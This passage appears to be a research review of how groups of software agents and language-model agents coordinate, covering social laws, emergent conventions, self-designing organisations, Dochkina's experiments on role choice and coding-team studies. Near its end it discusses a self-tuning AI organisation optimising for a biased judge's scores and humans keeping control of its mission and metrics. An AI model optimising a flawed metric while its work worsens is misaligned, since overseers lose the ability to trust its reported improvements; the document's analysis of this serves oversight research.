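| 1 (using A) and 3 (using B) | −1 | Robot 1: −1, 0. Robot 3: 0, −1 | Robot 1 switches to B and robot 3 to A |
| 2 (A) and 3 (A) | 1 | Robot 2: 1, 0. Robot 3: 1, −1 | Both stay with A |
| 3 (A) and 4 (B) | −1 | Robot 3: 0, −1. Robot 4: 0, −1 | Robot 3 stays with A, robot 4 switches to A |
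| 1 (B) and 2 (A) | −1 | Robot 1: −1, −1. Robot 2: 0, 0 | Both are tied, so neither switches |
| 1 (B) and 4 (A) | −1 | Robot 1: −1, −2. Robot 4: −1, −1 | Robot 1 switches to A, robot 4 is tied and stays |

All four robots now use A, and every further meeting adds to their totals for A. A different sequence of meetings could have led them to settle on B. In this game, the rule amounts to choosing whichever option most of an agent's past partners used, because meeting an A user either adds 1 to the agent's total for A or subtracts 1 from its total for B. Either way, A gains 1 relative to B.

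Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the probability of the group reaching a convention approaches 1 as the agents keep playing, and that once they reach one they never leave it. The proof describes a sequence of meetings that would produce agreement from any starting point. Two agents with the same option meet repeatedly until all the others have forgotten their earlier meetings, and then one of the two converts the others one at a time. Such a sequence is bound to happen eventually, but the proof does not show that it will happen soon.

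They also proved that, under any rule that uses only an agent's own experience, the number of rounds needed to reach a convention must grow at least in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is now the number of agents. This is because only two agents meet in each round, and an agent that has met nobody can't have learned the convention. In a group of 100, about one agent on average has still met nobody after 230 rounds.

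Simulations came close to this limit. When agents remembered only the last 3*n* rounds, all of them adopted the same option in fewer than 3*n* log *n* rounds, or about 1,400 for a group of 100. Forgetting helped because old observations recorded what other agents did before they switched. A run counted as successful if more than 85% of the agents agreed after 800 rounds. With full memory, 3,010 of 4,000 runs succeeded, and the number rose to 3,298 when agents wiped their memories each time they switched. Updating less often only slowed the group down. It took more than four times as many options to halve the number of successful runs.

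The same rule can produce cooperation, but much less effectively. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors lose 2 each, while a lone defector gains 3 and its partner loses 3. The group is certain to cooperate eventually, because defectors who meet each other lose and so have a reason to switch. In practice this took so long that the rule was useless for most purposes.

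That result also depends on agents following the rule faithfully. An agent that knew the payoffs and cared only about its own would defect. Even in the coordination game, the rule works only if mismatches have negative payoffs. If matches had a payoff of 2 and mismatches 0, the agents would have just as much reason to agree, but none would ever switch, because the total for an untried option stays at zero and the total for the current option can't fall below it. The agents chose the convention themselves, using a learning rule that a designer had chosen and given to all of them.

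### What the designer has to know

To write a social law, a designer needs to know what the agents can do and sense and what goals they may have, but not their actual plans. To rely on a convention emerging, the designer needs to know only that the agents will get some feedback that rewards agreement.

Agents that have to develop a convention themselves make mistakes along the way. A designer who could name a widget in advance would tell all 100 robots to use it, and they would agree from the start instead of after hundreds of rounds. Wasting a few parts may be acceptable when nobody could have written the rule earlier, but robots that used the same method to learn which side of the aisle to use would have to learn from collisions. The two papers study different problems, so they don't show which approach performs better, but they suggest that a law is preferable where the designer knows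 enough to write one and early mistakes are serious.

A law works well under changes that its designers allowed for. Under the traffic laws, robots can receive new destinations at any time without consulting anyone. But the size of the blocks depends on the number of robots, so a fleet that grows beyond the planned number needs a new plan. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz looked for useful laws with as few constraints as possible in *Minimal Social Laws* (1998), because fewer constraints leave an agent more room to adjust when its abilities or goals change.

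Conventions adapt to some changes and not others. A newcomer that uses the wrong widget will switch after one mismatch. If widget A stopped working, a robot with full memory and totals of 200 for A and 0 for B would have to fail 201 times before it switched, which is another argument for a short memory. If B became much better while A still worked, no robot would find out, because robots don't try an alternative while their current choice works. Conventions may also be fragile when the payoffs are less simple. In *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, Sugawara found that learning agents developed conventions for resolving conflicts, but that the stability of these conventions depended on the payoffs.

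One weakness of laws is that agents may break them. The 1995 paper assumes that every agent obeys, and leaves open how much damage a rogue agent could do. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that if each agent has a different designer, some designers may find it irrational to follow a given law. The traffic guarantees hold only "as long as all agents play by the rules", so one robot driving the wrong way removes them for every robot.

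### Organisations that redesign themselves

Besides rules such as keeping to the right, an organisation has to settle who does what and who reports to whom. Researchers in *organisational self-design* studied whether agents could decide this themselves while running, and change it when it stopped working.

The idea came out of trouble with a speech-understanding system that had three processing nodes. A node that had already solved its part of the problem could not turn to anything else, so it went on producing worse solutions. A node with noisy data would quickly reach a wrong answer and send it to the others, distracting them from better data. In *The Use of Meta-Level Control for Coordination*, Corkill and Lesser (1983) proposed that the network maintain a general structure of responsibilities and that each node work out its own activities within it.

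Corkill and Lesser (1984), in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, explain why neither half is enough alone. Communication is limited, so no node sees the whole problem, and a central controller would be a single point of failure. Working out every node's activities in detail would take more effort than it was worth, even in a small network. They therefore aimed for a good enough structure, in which some node covered each part of the problem, the nodes could combine their results, and all this fit within the available computing and communication.

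A network's structure may become inadequate over time. For example, if the node that combines the workers' results becomes overloaded, the network might hand more decisions to the workers or add a middle layer. In self-design, the network monitors itself for such problems, generates alternatives and compares the benefit of each with the effort of reorganising. It could choose from a prepared "cookbook" that matches situations to structures, or use general knowledge about organisations to invent one. With a cookbook, the agents decide when to reorganise, but they can only adopt structures that a designer has already chosen.

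Corkill and Lesser built a simulated network of sensor nodes that tracked vehicles by sound, and stored each node's role as data that could change during a run. They had planned the self-design component but not yet built it. Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser (1990), in *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems*, implemented a simpler form of self-design with agents made of if-then rules. An overloaded agent splits in two so that both halves can work in parallel, and agents merge again when the load lightens. They merge because they share hardware with other programs and should not use more of it than they need, although splitting as far as possible would be fastest.

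Splitting a set of rules is harder than copying a worker, because the two halves may depend on each other's conclusions. Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo (1992), in *Organization self-design of distributed production systems*, therefore gave the agents explicit knowledge of which interactions between them were possible and which were necessary. In their simulations, the organisation adapted to changing demands. The agents determined their own number and which rules each held, but the researchers supplied the two operations available to them, splitting and merging.

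In *Decentralized Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organizations*, Kota, Gibbins and Jennings simulated a fixed set of agents that could change the links between them. The agents have different skills, and they receive tasks and pass on the parts they can't do. They decide when and how to form or dissolve working relationships using only the history of their own interactions. For example, an agent that keeps reaching the same specialist through an intermediary has a reason to form a direct link.

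In an earlier workshop paper, Kota and colleagues found that self-adapting organisations performed considerably better than those with a fixed structure and those that changed at random. The comparison with random change rules out the possibility that any change would have helped. Kota's thesis, *Self-adapting agent organisations*, reports performance at 70–90% of that of an idealised central allocator, and 10–45% above that of rival decentralised methods. By 2012, Kota and colleagues reported a lead of 10–60% over the best decentralised methods of the time.

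The central allocator in these simulations is omniscient, so its performance is an upper bound, not an estimate of what a real manager would achieve. The adaptive organisations came within 10–30% of it using only local information, which is a strong result for structure that agents form themselves. It is weaker evidence about where structure should come from, because the fixed organisations differed from the adaptive ones in shape as well as in source. A designer who had seen the same history might have chosen equally good links.

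### Starting from the agents or from the organisation

By the 2000s, researchers were divided over what a designer should specify. *Agent-centred* methods specify the agents and let the organisation emerge from their behaviour. *Organisation-centred* methods specify the organisation explicitly, separately from the agents that will join it.

The best-known minimal version of the organisation-centred approach is AGR ("agent, group, role"), which Jacques Ferber, Olivier Gutknecht and Fabien Michel set out in *From Agents to Organizations* (2003). An agent can belong to several groups and play one or more roles in each, and two agents can communicate only if they share a group. Ferber and his colleagues deliberately left open how an agent thinks, so a designer could replace a simple program with a far more capable one in the same role without changing the organisation's description.

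Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced MOISE+ in 2002. It specifies an organisation in three parts. The structural part defines roles, groups and the links between roles, including who has authority over whom. The functional part breaks the group's goals into plans and bundles them into missions. The deontic part connects the two by stating which roles may or must take on which missions. In a football team, the structural part would define defenders and attackers, the functional part would lay out how to score, and the deontic part would oblige certain players to carry out certain steps. Because the parts are separate, the team can change its plan of attack without redefining its positions.

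Ferber and his colleagues objected that in an agent-centred system any agent can usually contact any other, which makes the system hard to secure and its overall behaviour hard to predict. Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues, who want to bring these methods to teams of language models, recently made a version of this argument in *LAMAS*. They argue that agents pursuing their own goals may produce results nobody wants, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Negotiation can solve this only in small groups, and developers can't foresee what the agents will agree on. An explicit organisation limits what the agents may do from the start. Dellen and colleagues also argue that current language-model agents are highly likely to fail when they organise themselves, but that could change as models improve.

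Supporters of the agent-centred view could point to the factory robots, whose designer could not foresee the widgets, or to Corkill and Lesser's overloaded node, which needed a different structure from the one it started with. An explicit organisation also depends on agents obeying it, an assumption that was also a problem for social laws.

*LAMAS* tries to answer the objection about change by letting the organisation alter itself. Every position has a permanent "position agent", which stores and supervises the position's rights and duties. A separate "member agent" does the work, and may be a language model, an ordinary program or a person. Members can come and go while the positions remain. The agents can also run a protocol that changes the organisation, including its rules for when to reorganise, after testing the likely effects in a simplified simulation. A designer writes the first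 structure and the procedure for amending it, and the agents may write later versions.

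## Four ways of dividing work, from assigned to self-chosen roles

Dellen and colleagues argued that today's language-model agents would very probably fail if they had to organise themselves. Dochkina tested this in March 2026 with eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents, about 20,810 configurations and more than 25,000 task runs. Groups did best when a designer fixed the order of work and the agents chose their own roles. They did worse when one agent assigned the roles, and worse still when all the agents chose their roles at the same time.

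Dochkina advises engineers to give agents "a mission, a protocol, and a capable model" and to stop assigning roles in advance. The ranking of the methods seems fairly reliable, at least on Dochkina's tasks, but the advice is less well supported because agents in the best-performing groups could also see more of one another's work.

### One task under four protocols

Suppose a company discovers that somebody has copied its customer database, and eight agents must write a response plan. The plan has to explain how the intruder got in, what the law requires, what to tell customers and how to prevent another breach.

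Under the *Coordinator* protocol, Agent 0 makes Agent 1 the investigator and Agent 2 the lawyer, and it may leave some agents out. Agent 2 then writes about legal deadlines from Agent 0's plan, without knowing which records Agent 1 thinks have leaked.

Under *Sequential*, the agents take turns and each chooses its own role. Agent 0 might choose to be the investigator and write that part of the plan. Agent 1 reads it, notices that nobody has covered the law, and writes a legal section about the particular records that leaked. Agent 5 may find that the plan already contains everything it could add, and abstain. Because the order never changes, Agent 0 always starts from nothing and Agent 7 always sees what the other seven did.

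Under *Broadcast*, all eight agents first announce what they intend to do, then read the announcements and choose their roles. If three announce that they will be the lawyer, all three may notice the clash and switch, which leaves the plan without a lawyer.

Under *Shared*, the agents have a common memory of earlier tasks and choose their roles simultaneously. They may learn from the memory that Agent 3 usually does legal work, but they can't see what the others are choosing for this breach, which may need two lawyers.

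| Protocol | What an agent knows about the others | When agents act | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Agent 0's plan | Agent 0 first, then the rest together | One for the plan, then one per worker |
| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent | One at a time | One per agent |
| Broadcast | What the others say they will do | Everyone together, twice | Two per agent |
| Shared | What the others did on past tasks | Everyone together, once | One per agent |

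Sequential needs no more calls than Shared, but it takes much longer because each agent has to wait for all the earlier ones. The agents also have more to read. If every agent contributes, eight agents read 28 earlier contributions in total, and 64 agents read 2,016. Dochkina lists the delay as a limitation and suggests batches, in which a group of agents works in parallel and the next group reads everything produced so far. With batches of eight, 64 agents would need eight steps instead of 64.

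Dochkina also tried four protocols modelled on biology and promised a companion paper about them. In one of these, Ripple, information spreads through the group in waves. In preliminary tests, Ripple roughly matched Sequential on the hardest tasks and let more agents work at once.

### The results

Dochkina wrote the tasks for the experiment and sorted them into four levels. L1 tasks stay within one field, L3 tasks have several phases, and L4 tasks are adversarial. A language model graded the results on criteria such as completeness and how easy they were to act on. Dochkina combined the grades into a quality score between 0 and 1.

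In the pilot, which used eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, Coordinator scored 0.640, Sequential 0.724, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. Sequential scored 13% higher than Coordinator and 44% higher than Shared. The gap between Sequential and Shared was 1.86 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

The main comparison between Sequential and Coordinator used 16 agents and 120 tasks per model. Sequential scored 12 to 14% higher with each of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. On L3 tasks with Claude, for example, it scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767. The best evidence in the study is that the advantage was so similar across models from three different companies. Dochkina made many comparisons without formally correcting for their number, but these results would remain significant after a correction for 20 comparisons.

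Dochkina also reports a 44% gap in quality between Sequential and Shared on one model, and a gap of about 14% between Claude and GLM-5 on one protocol. Dochkina incorrectly describes these gaps as the shares of variation in quality explained by protocol choice and model choice. Elsewhere Dochkina puts the spread between models at up to 174%, so whether protocols or models seem to matter more depends on which ones we compare.

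Groups of 256 agents did no better than groups of 64 and cost 4.6 times as much. Cost therefore grew slightly faster than the number of agents in this range, although Dochkina describes the system as scaling sub-linearly. The result suggests that performance doesn't collapse in very large groups, but failing to detect a difference (p = 0.61) is weaker evidence than showing that the two sizes perform equally.

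### The endogeneity paradox

Dochkina orders the four protocols from imposed to self-made organisation: Coordinator, Sequential, Broadcast and Shared. Quality rises from Coordinator to Sequential and then drops sharply. The best results came from Sequential, which imposes only the order of work and lets agents choose their roles, rather than from the protocols with the most control or the most freedom. Dochkina calls this the *endogeneity paradox*.

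Dochkina's explanation is that an agent under Sequential knows what the others have actually done on the current task. Similarly, each team in a sports draft sees all the earlier picks before choosing a player, so it can fill the gaps in its squad without a central planner. Intentions may change before agents act on them, and past habits may not suit the current task. A coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement before any work has been done.

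This is plausible, but if it is right, there isn't much of a paradox. Suppose we rank the protocols by how well each agent knows what the others are contributing. Sequential comes first, because its agents read finished work. Coordinator is probably second, because a plan at least settles who does what, and the other two come last. The scores fall as the information gets worse, so we can explain them without assuming that autonomy helped.

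To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to independently vary who chooses the roles and what the agents can see. Dochkina's pilot tests three of the four combinations.

| | Agents can't see earlier work on the task | Agents see earlier work on the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Another agent assigns roles** | Coordinator: 0.640 | Not tested |
| **Agents choose their own roles** | Broadcast: 0.510; Shared: 0.503 | Sequential: 0.724 |

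The missing group would have Agent 0 assign the roles and then let the agents work in order, each reading what came before. The other groups give a rough idea of how it might score. Agents that chose their own roles scored about 0.21 higher when they could see earlier work than they did under Broadcast. Among agents that couldn't see earlier work, those that chose their roles scored 0.13 lower than those that were assigned them. If the two effects added up, the missing group would score about 0.85, well ahead of Sequential.

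Having both a plan and a view of earlier work probably helps less than the sum of the two, because each prevents agents from duplicating one another's work. A bad plan could also stop an agent from filling a gap it can see. But the calculation shows how far the pilot is from establishing that agents should choose their own roles. In the simulation by Raveendran and colleagues, filling gaps helped just as much when a manager did it as when the workers did.

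In a theoretical reply, Lerer attributes Sequential's success to *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lerer argues that a fixed order is the least structure that can produce common knowledge among agents with different aims, and that the agents don't have to work out what the others are thinking. Lerer extends the argument to courts and two-chamber legislatures but adds no new data.

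The account fits the first agent's contribution, which every later agent reads, better than the seventh agent's, which only the eighth reads. Under this account, free choice of roles also has no particular advantage, because a team with assigned roles and the same order would have just as much common knowledge.

### Evidence on the missing comparison

Some later experiments come close to the missing cell. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate requirements for the same program, so neither agent chose its task. In the harder cases, the two requirements called for conflicting changes to the same code, though a careful programmer could satisfy both.

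When two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other, they met both requirements in 16% of these cases. Giving them a shared file for messages raised this only to between 20% and 22%. When the second agent instead started from the first one's finished code, the pair succeeded in 54% of cases at almost the same cost. This was close to the 62% achieved by a single agent given both requirements. Across six set-ups with other models, having the second agent start from the first one's code raised average success from 19% to 60%.

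This looks much like the gap between Broadcast and Sequential, but here autonomy can't explain the difference. Information may not fully explain it either, because agents that take turns never have to merge two separate sets of changes, which is where many of the parallel pairs failed. More information could also do harm. When agents could see the history of who had changed what, they overwrote earlier work in 30% of hand-offs instead of 15%, often because they mistook the other agent's changes for a failed attempt at their own task.

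Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested the effect of removing roles while still letting agents see earlier work. Three agents took turns in a fixed order to solve competition mathematics problems, reading a shared history. In one condition they had the roles of planner, executor and reviewer. In the other, all three received the same short instruction to continue the work. Both conditions used the same model, order and maximum number of calls.

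Removing the roles made almost no difference to how often a team's first answer was right, except with gpt-oss, where teams without roles did 5 percentage points better. With gemma-4, teams with and without roles were right equally often, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. With Llama-3.3, the difference was small.

The two conditions did differ after a wrong answer, when an evaluator told the team that it had failed and gave a hint. With gemma-4, teams without roles went on to solve 61% of the problems they had first got wrong, compared with 22% for teams with roles. Yang and colleagues traced much of the gap to the reviewer role rather than to a benefit of freedom. Teams with roles needed the reviewer's approval before they could submit anything, and reviewers often withheld it, so these teams received fewer verdicts and hints.

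In a further run on 400 problems, the team kept its roles but had to submit an answer in every round. Its recovery rate rose from 20% to 61%, and a direct comparison showed no difference from the team without roles. This was a single exploratory run with one model, but it shows that a role can give an agent a power that has little to do with dividing the work, and that removing the role also removes that power.

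Neither experiment quite supplies the missing comparison between assigned and self-chosen roles. Yang and colleagues took roles away but never invited the agents to choose new ones, and they used mathematics problems, which one agent can solve alone, rather than a task with parts to share out, such as a response plan. The flat laptop team of Agachan and colleagues had the right arrangement, with assigned roles, a fixed order and a shared record, but there was no self-selecting team to compare it with. The present evidence shows that seeing finished work matters a good deal, but leaves open whether choosing one's own role adds anything.

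### Invented roles and real specialisation

In Dochkina's experiments, groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names and groups of 64 invented 5,010. The groups of 64 used more than half of their names only once. Dochkina's index of how consistently agents kept the same role from task to task was near zero. Dochkina concludes from this that a language model's role comes from the task and is not a position the agent holds.

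The number of titles is weak evidence of how the agents divided the work. "Security lead" and "head of security" are two names for one job, and two agents with very different titles may write similar things. A model that has to make up a title for each new task will produce thousands of them whether or not it specialises.

Professional titles alone also seem to have very little effect. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on data-analysis tasks and found that agents with such titles performed no better than agents with no role. Giving the agents a procedure written by experts did change how they worked, and raised their scores on two of the datasets from roughly 42 and 65 to above 94 out of 100.

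Evidence from behaviour is more useful, but it is mixed. Yang and colleagues counted how often all three agents gave their own final answer in the first round. This happened in at most 12% of cases with assigned roles and at least 85% without them, so agents without roles usually did not divide the work, even though they could read one another's. But the instructions asked each agent for an answer, which must account for some of this.

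*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) gives Dochkina more support. In 13,786 coded messages from 208 runs without assigned roles, agents in a group came to behave differently from one another, while agents working alone showed almost no such pattern. The differences were much richer in groups that mixed several models than in groups of one model. Dochkina's 16-agent groups each used a single model, so we should expect less real specialisation in them than the variety of titles suggests.

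Dochkina also treats abstention as a sign of maturity. Claude agents declined to take part 8.6% of the time, and in one experiment 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing under Sequential had chosen to withdraw. Under Coordinator, Agent 0 had excluded all 60. (A figure caption gives the voluntary share as 38%, but 38 out of 60 is 63%.) Dochkina links voluntary abstention to higher quality, citing scores of 0.875 for Sequential and 0.767 for Coordinator. These are overall scores, and the two differ in several other ways, so the comparison can't show that abstaining helped. Abstaining also still uses compute, since the agent has to read the earlier work before deciding to stay out, while a coordinator can leave an agent out without calling it.

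The hierarchies were shallow. Dochkina measured *hierarchy depth* as the longest chain of agents who depended on one another's work, and it rose only from 1 to 2 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents. It also rose from 1.22 on the easiest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest, which Dochkina interprets as groups building deeper organisations for harder problems. The rise was uneven, with the lowest figure, 1.06, on L2 tasks. An agent can depend on a colleague's findings without being under that colleague's authority, so the measure may mostly reflect how much the parts of a task depend on one another.

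### Is there a capability threshold?

Dochkina argues that only strong models can organise themselves, and that weaker ones still need rigid structure. In groups of eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, a gain of 3.5% from free roles. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, a loss of 9.6%. Dochkina places the threshold for self-organisation between these two models and says that, to cross it, models need to judge their own competence, reason in multiple steps and follow instructions closely.

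Two models are weak evidence for a threshold. They differ in many ways besides capability, and Claude's gain is only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. GLM-5, supposedly too weak for self-organisation, also did at least 12% better when it chose its own roles under Sequential than under Coordinator, which did not allow this. A model that does badly with free roles in one protocol and well in another may just need to see what the other agents have done.

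Dochkina takes GLM-5's low abstention rate, 0.8%, as a sign that the model can't judge its own competence, but also writes that models below the threshold abstain too much and leave parts of the task undone. Either could be a weakness, but if both high and low rates count as signs of a weak model, we can't use the abstention rate to tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

This comparison is also Dochkina's closest test of role choice by itself. For Claude, role choice added 3.5%, a quarter of Sequential's 14% advantage over Coordinator. The comparison is rough because the group sizes differed and the tasks may have too, but it fits the idea that most of the advantage came from information. It is also more relevant than the main result to the advice against assigning roles. Under Coordinator, Agent 0 drew up new roles for every task, so Sequential's advantage does not show that permanent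 roles are a mistake.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and found that self-organisation varies greatly between them. Groups of four identical agents had to make a decision, but each agent held only some of the facts. An agent could read one message or give its reading allowance to another agent. If enough agents gave their allowances to the same agent, it could read everything and become a *hub*.

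Qwen3.8-27B agents formed a hub in about a third of runs, and their accuracy rose from 50% to 68% when they could transfer the allowance. Three other Qwen models and GLM-4.5-Air never formed a hub, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b formed one in fewer than 5% of runs. The ability may well appear only in some models, but model size alone doesn't determine it. A group's success at one kind of self-organisation also may not predict its success at another.

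Accuracy in the Qwen groups rose further, to 86%, when the researchers appointed the hub. These groups also used roughly half the tokens, because self-organising agents spent about two-thirds of theirs negotiating and waiting. An extra round of planning raised the self-organising groups' accuracy to 82%, but they still used far more tokens. Sequential may work partly because its agents choose roles but never have to agree on an order, so they avoid most of the negotiation.

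### Recovery from shocks

Dochkina tested resilience in groups of 32 by removing a random agent, removing a hub agent, or replacing a quarter of the agents with a different model. Quality recovered within one iteration each time.

These tests used a *complete* network, in which every agent is linked to every other. No agent in such a network holds a central position like the one that mattered in Leavitt's wheel, so removing a "hub" may differ little from removing any other agent. Agents that invent new roles for each task also lose little when another agent is removed. A team whose members had built up separate knowledge over several weeks would be a harder test.

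The most resilient arrangement was what Dochkina calls the Spectral Hierarchy model, in which agents develop skill profiles over time and receive subtasks according to their competence. It scored 0.959 on the study's resilience index, against 0.919 and 0.844 for two alternatives. Its agents' roles also became more stable as groups grew, whereas self-chosen titles became less stable. So agents can specialise in a lasting way if something records their skills and matches tasks to them, although in this case the system assigned the subtasks.

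### The judge, the tasks and the missing single agent

Language models produced all the quality scores. Dochkina used GPT-4o as the judge at first and later GPT-5.4, and warns that scores from the two periods are not comparable. The rise from 0.724 in the pilot to 0.875 with 16 agents therefore cannot be read as an effect of larger groups, and the agents' model also changed. Dochkina names a human evaluation of 50 to 100 tasks as a priority.

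The choice of judge mattered in the laptop experiment, where five models graded the same reports. Agachan and colleagues found little agreement between the models about absolute scores. GPT-5.4 was by far the harshest, and on clarity it leaned towards the hierarchical teams, while the other four preferred the flat ones. Two human raters, who didn't know which team had written which report, also disagreed with each other. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19. Sequential's lead over Coordinator is larger than the differences in that experiment, so a change of judge might not reverse it. A bias shared by all language models, such as a preference for long answers, would be harder to detect.

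The tasks limit the findings too. Dochkina designed them to resemble business problems at several levels of difficulty, and acknowledges that established benchmarks or real company work would be a better test. Groups of 32 and 64 GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 0.61 on L4 but 0.99 on both of the easier levels, which leaves almost no room on those levels for one way of organising to beat another. Some companies' systems also limited how many requests Dochkina could send, so certain models completed fewer tasks, and the tasks they did complete may not be typical.

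Dochkina reports no single-agent baseline, so we can't tell from the study whether any of these groups was worth running. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) made that comparison on questions that require combining several facts, giving one agent and various teams the same budget of thinking tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 100 tokens, a sequential team answered 46% of questions correctly and a single agent answered 33%. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led by 55% to 51%, and it kept a smaller lead at most larger budgets.

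The budgets in that comparison are the ones the researchers requested, and the usage figures from the models were unreliable. The sequential team also wrote more visible text, which, if anything, should have helped it. Questions with short answers may favour a single agent more than long plans with many parts do.

### What humans should fix

Dochkina ends by proposing three rings that define how much control people should have over each part of an AI organisation. Only humans may change the innermost ring, which contains the mission, the values and the agents' right to abstain, because mistakes there would spread through the whole system. The system may propose changes to the second ring, which contains metrics, governance and auditing, but humans must approve them. In the outer ring, the system adjusts its own coordination settings, such as batch size, by testing two versions and keeping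 the better one.

Dochkina has not tested this theoretical model. The experiments give it little support, since the rule that seems to have mattered most, working in order, came from a human designer. No group in the study had to find a good protocol for itself. A group that started with Shared might well discover Sequential by trial, because the difference in quality is so large.

A system that tunes itself will also optimise for whatever the second ring measures. If its judge gives long answers higher scores, the system will keep the protocols that produce them, and each change will look like an improvement. Besides approving the metrics, humans would need to read the work themselves regularly to check that a higher score still meant a better plan.

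## Coding teams with assigned or self-claimed tasks

Testing whether code works measures a team's performance more reliably than an LLM judge does. Programming also lets researchers decide exactly which parts of a job depend on which others. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared teams that received their tasks in advance with teams whose members claimed tasks as they worked. The teams with assigned tasks were faster and made fewer errors, but they also started with a good plan that they didn't have to make themselves.

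The predictions came from research on *distributed systems*, in which many computers share a job and coordinate by sending messages. Engineers have studied for decades how such systems slow down or become inconsistent, and Mieczkowski and colleagues expected language-model teams to have the same problems.

Each project consisted of twenty short Python functions, each in its own file. The researchers specified what each function should do and wrote tests for it. One project was a mathematics library, another analysed sales data, and the third drew graphics. Some functions used others. In the mathematics library, for example, the variance function used the mean function, which used the sum function.

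Every project came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, two functions formed a chain that had to be written in order, and the other eighteen were independent. The chain had ten functions in the mixed version and sixteen in the highly serial one.

A team consisted of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. At the start of each round, every agent saw a list of the tasks with their status and owners, and then all the agents acted at once. They could edit files, run the tests and message one another. In the first experiment, a program assigned the whole chain to one agent and the other tasks to agents in turn. In the second, the agents claimed tasks from the list, but only tasks whose dependencies were complete.

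### How much faster a team can be

*Amdahl's law*, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, limits how much extra processors can speed up a fixed job. Suppose one agent needs an hour, and a share *p* of the work can run in parallel. The remaining 1 − *p* takes just as long however many agents there are. With *s* agents, the parallel share takes *p*/*s*, so the whole job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* hours. The speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new one:

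S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With five agents and *p* = 0.9, the job takes 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 hours, and the speedup is 1/0.28, or about 3.57.

| Version | Functions in the chain | *p* | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Amdahl's limit for any number of agents | Best possible schedule for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 0.9 | 3.57 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
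| Highly serial | 16 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The last column is higher than Amdahl's limit for five agents because that limit is calculated as if the other four wait while one does the serial part, which they don't have to do in these projects. If all functions take equally long, one agent can work through the ten-function chain while the other four write the ten independent functions. The team then finishes in half the time a single agent would need. A perfectly organised team could therefore exceed Amdahl's figures, which Mieczkowski and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

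The assigned teams gained most on highly parallel projects and almost nothing on highly serial ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. Their typical speedup across team sizes was only 2.19 even on the highly parallel projects. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of the shortfall from Amdahl's limit, while Claude's teams were not significantly below it.

### Three kinds of conflict

Self-claiming teams did much worse.

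| Median | Assigned tasks | Self-claimed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Test failures | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest member in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup below 1 means the team was slower than one agent. At these rates, a job that takes one agent ten minutes would take a team with assigned tasks about 7.4 minutes and a team with self-claimed tasks about 11.4 minutes.

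The real gap is probably larger, because when a team ran out of rounds, the researchers discarded the run and tried again, up to twice. Only self-claiming teams ran out of rounds, which led to 60 retries with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and 5 with Gemini. The system also did not check agents' reports that a task was complete, so the experiment measured how quickly teams worked and how often they failed tests on the way, but not how good the final code was.

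Many of the failures were *consistency conflicts*, in which agents act on different versions of something they share. Three kinds occurred in the self-claiming teams.

The first was simultaneous writing. In the opening round of one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the function that formats numbers for graphics. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. If both save their version, the later one replaces the earlier. The system locked a file while an agent was writing to it, but the next agent could still replace that work once the lock was released. The task list also showed the task as free to all three. The agents were identical and had the same information, so they made the same choice, much as the simulated workers in the second section would if they all had the same best task.

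Agents also overwrote work their teammates had finished in earlier rounds. For example, one agent might write the function for the mean, and another might later rewrite it to suit the variance function. Other functions that relied on the original may then fail their tests, and the agents that wrote them may not know why.

Finally, agents started tasks before the tasks they depended on were finished. An agent that writes the variance function before the mean function exists has to guess how the mean function will treat an empty list, for example. The system prevented agents from claiming such tasks, but evidently not from writing the code. For thirteen consecutive rounds, one Claude agent reported that the code for tasks 6 to 16 was written and passing its tests, but that the agent was still blocked on task 5. Since each function relied on the one before, task 5 presumably worked too, and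 the team was only waiting for someone to mark it complete.

### Talking and waiting

In a team of five agents, ten pairs can message each other, whereas a coordinator needs only four links to reach everyone else. Self-claiming teams sent more messages than assigned ones and had more *idle rounds*, in which agents talked but completed nothing. Larger teams also sent more messages than smaller ones.

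This growth may not continue in larger teams. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages in 1,902 runs of Claude coding teams. On a job with sixteen steps, teams of four sent an average of 21 messages, while teams of eight and sixteen both averaged 47. The largest teams had mostly stopped writing to individuals and instead addressed everyone at once.

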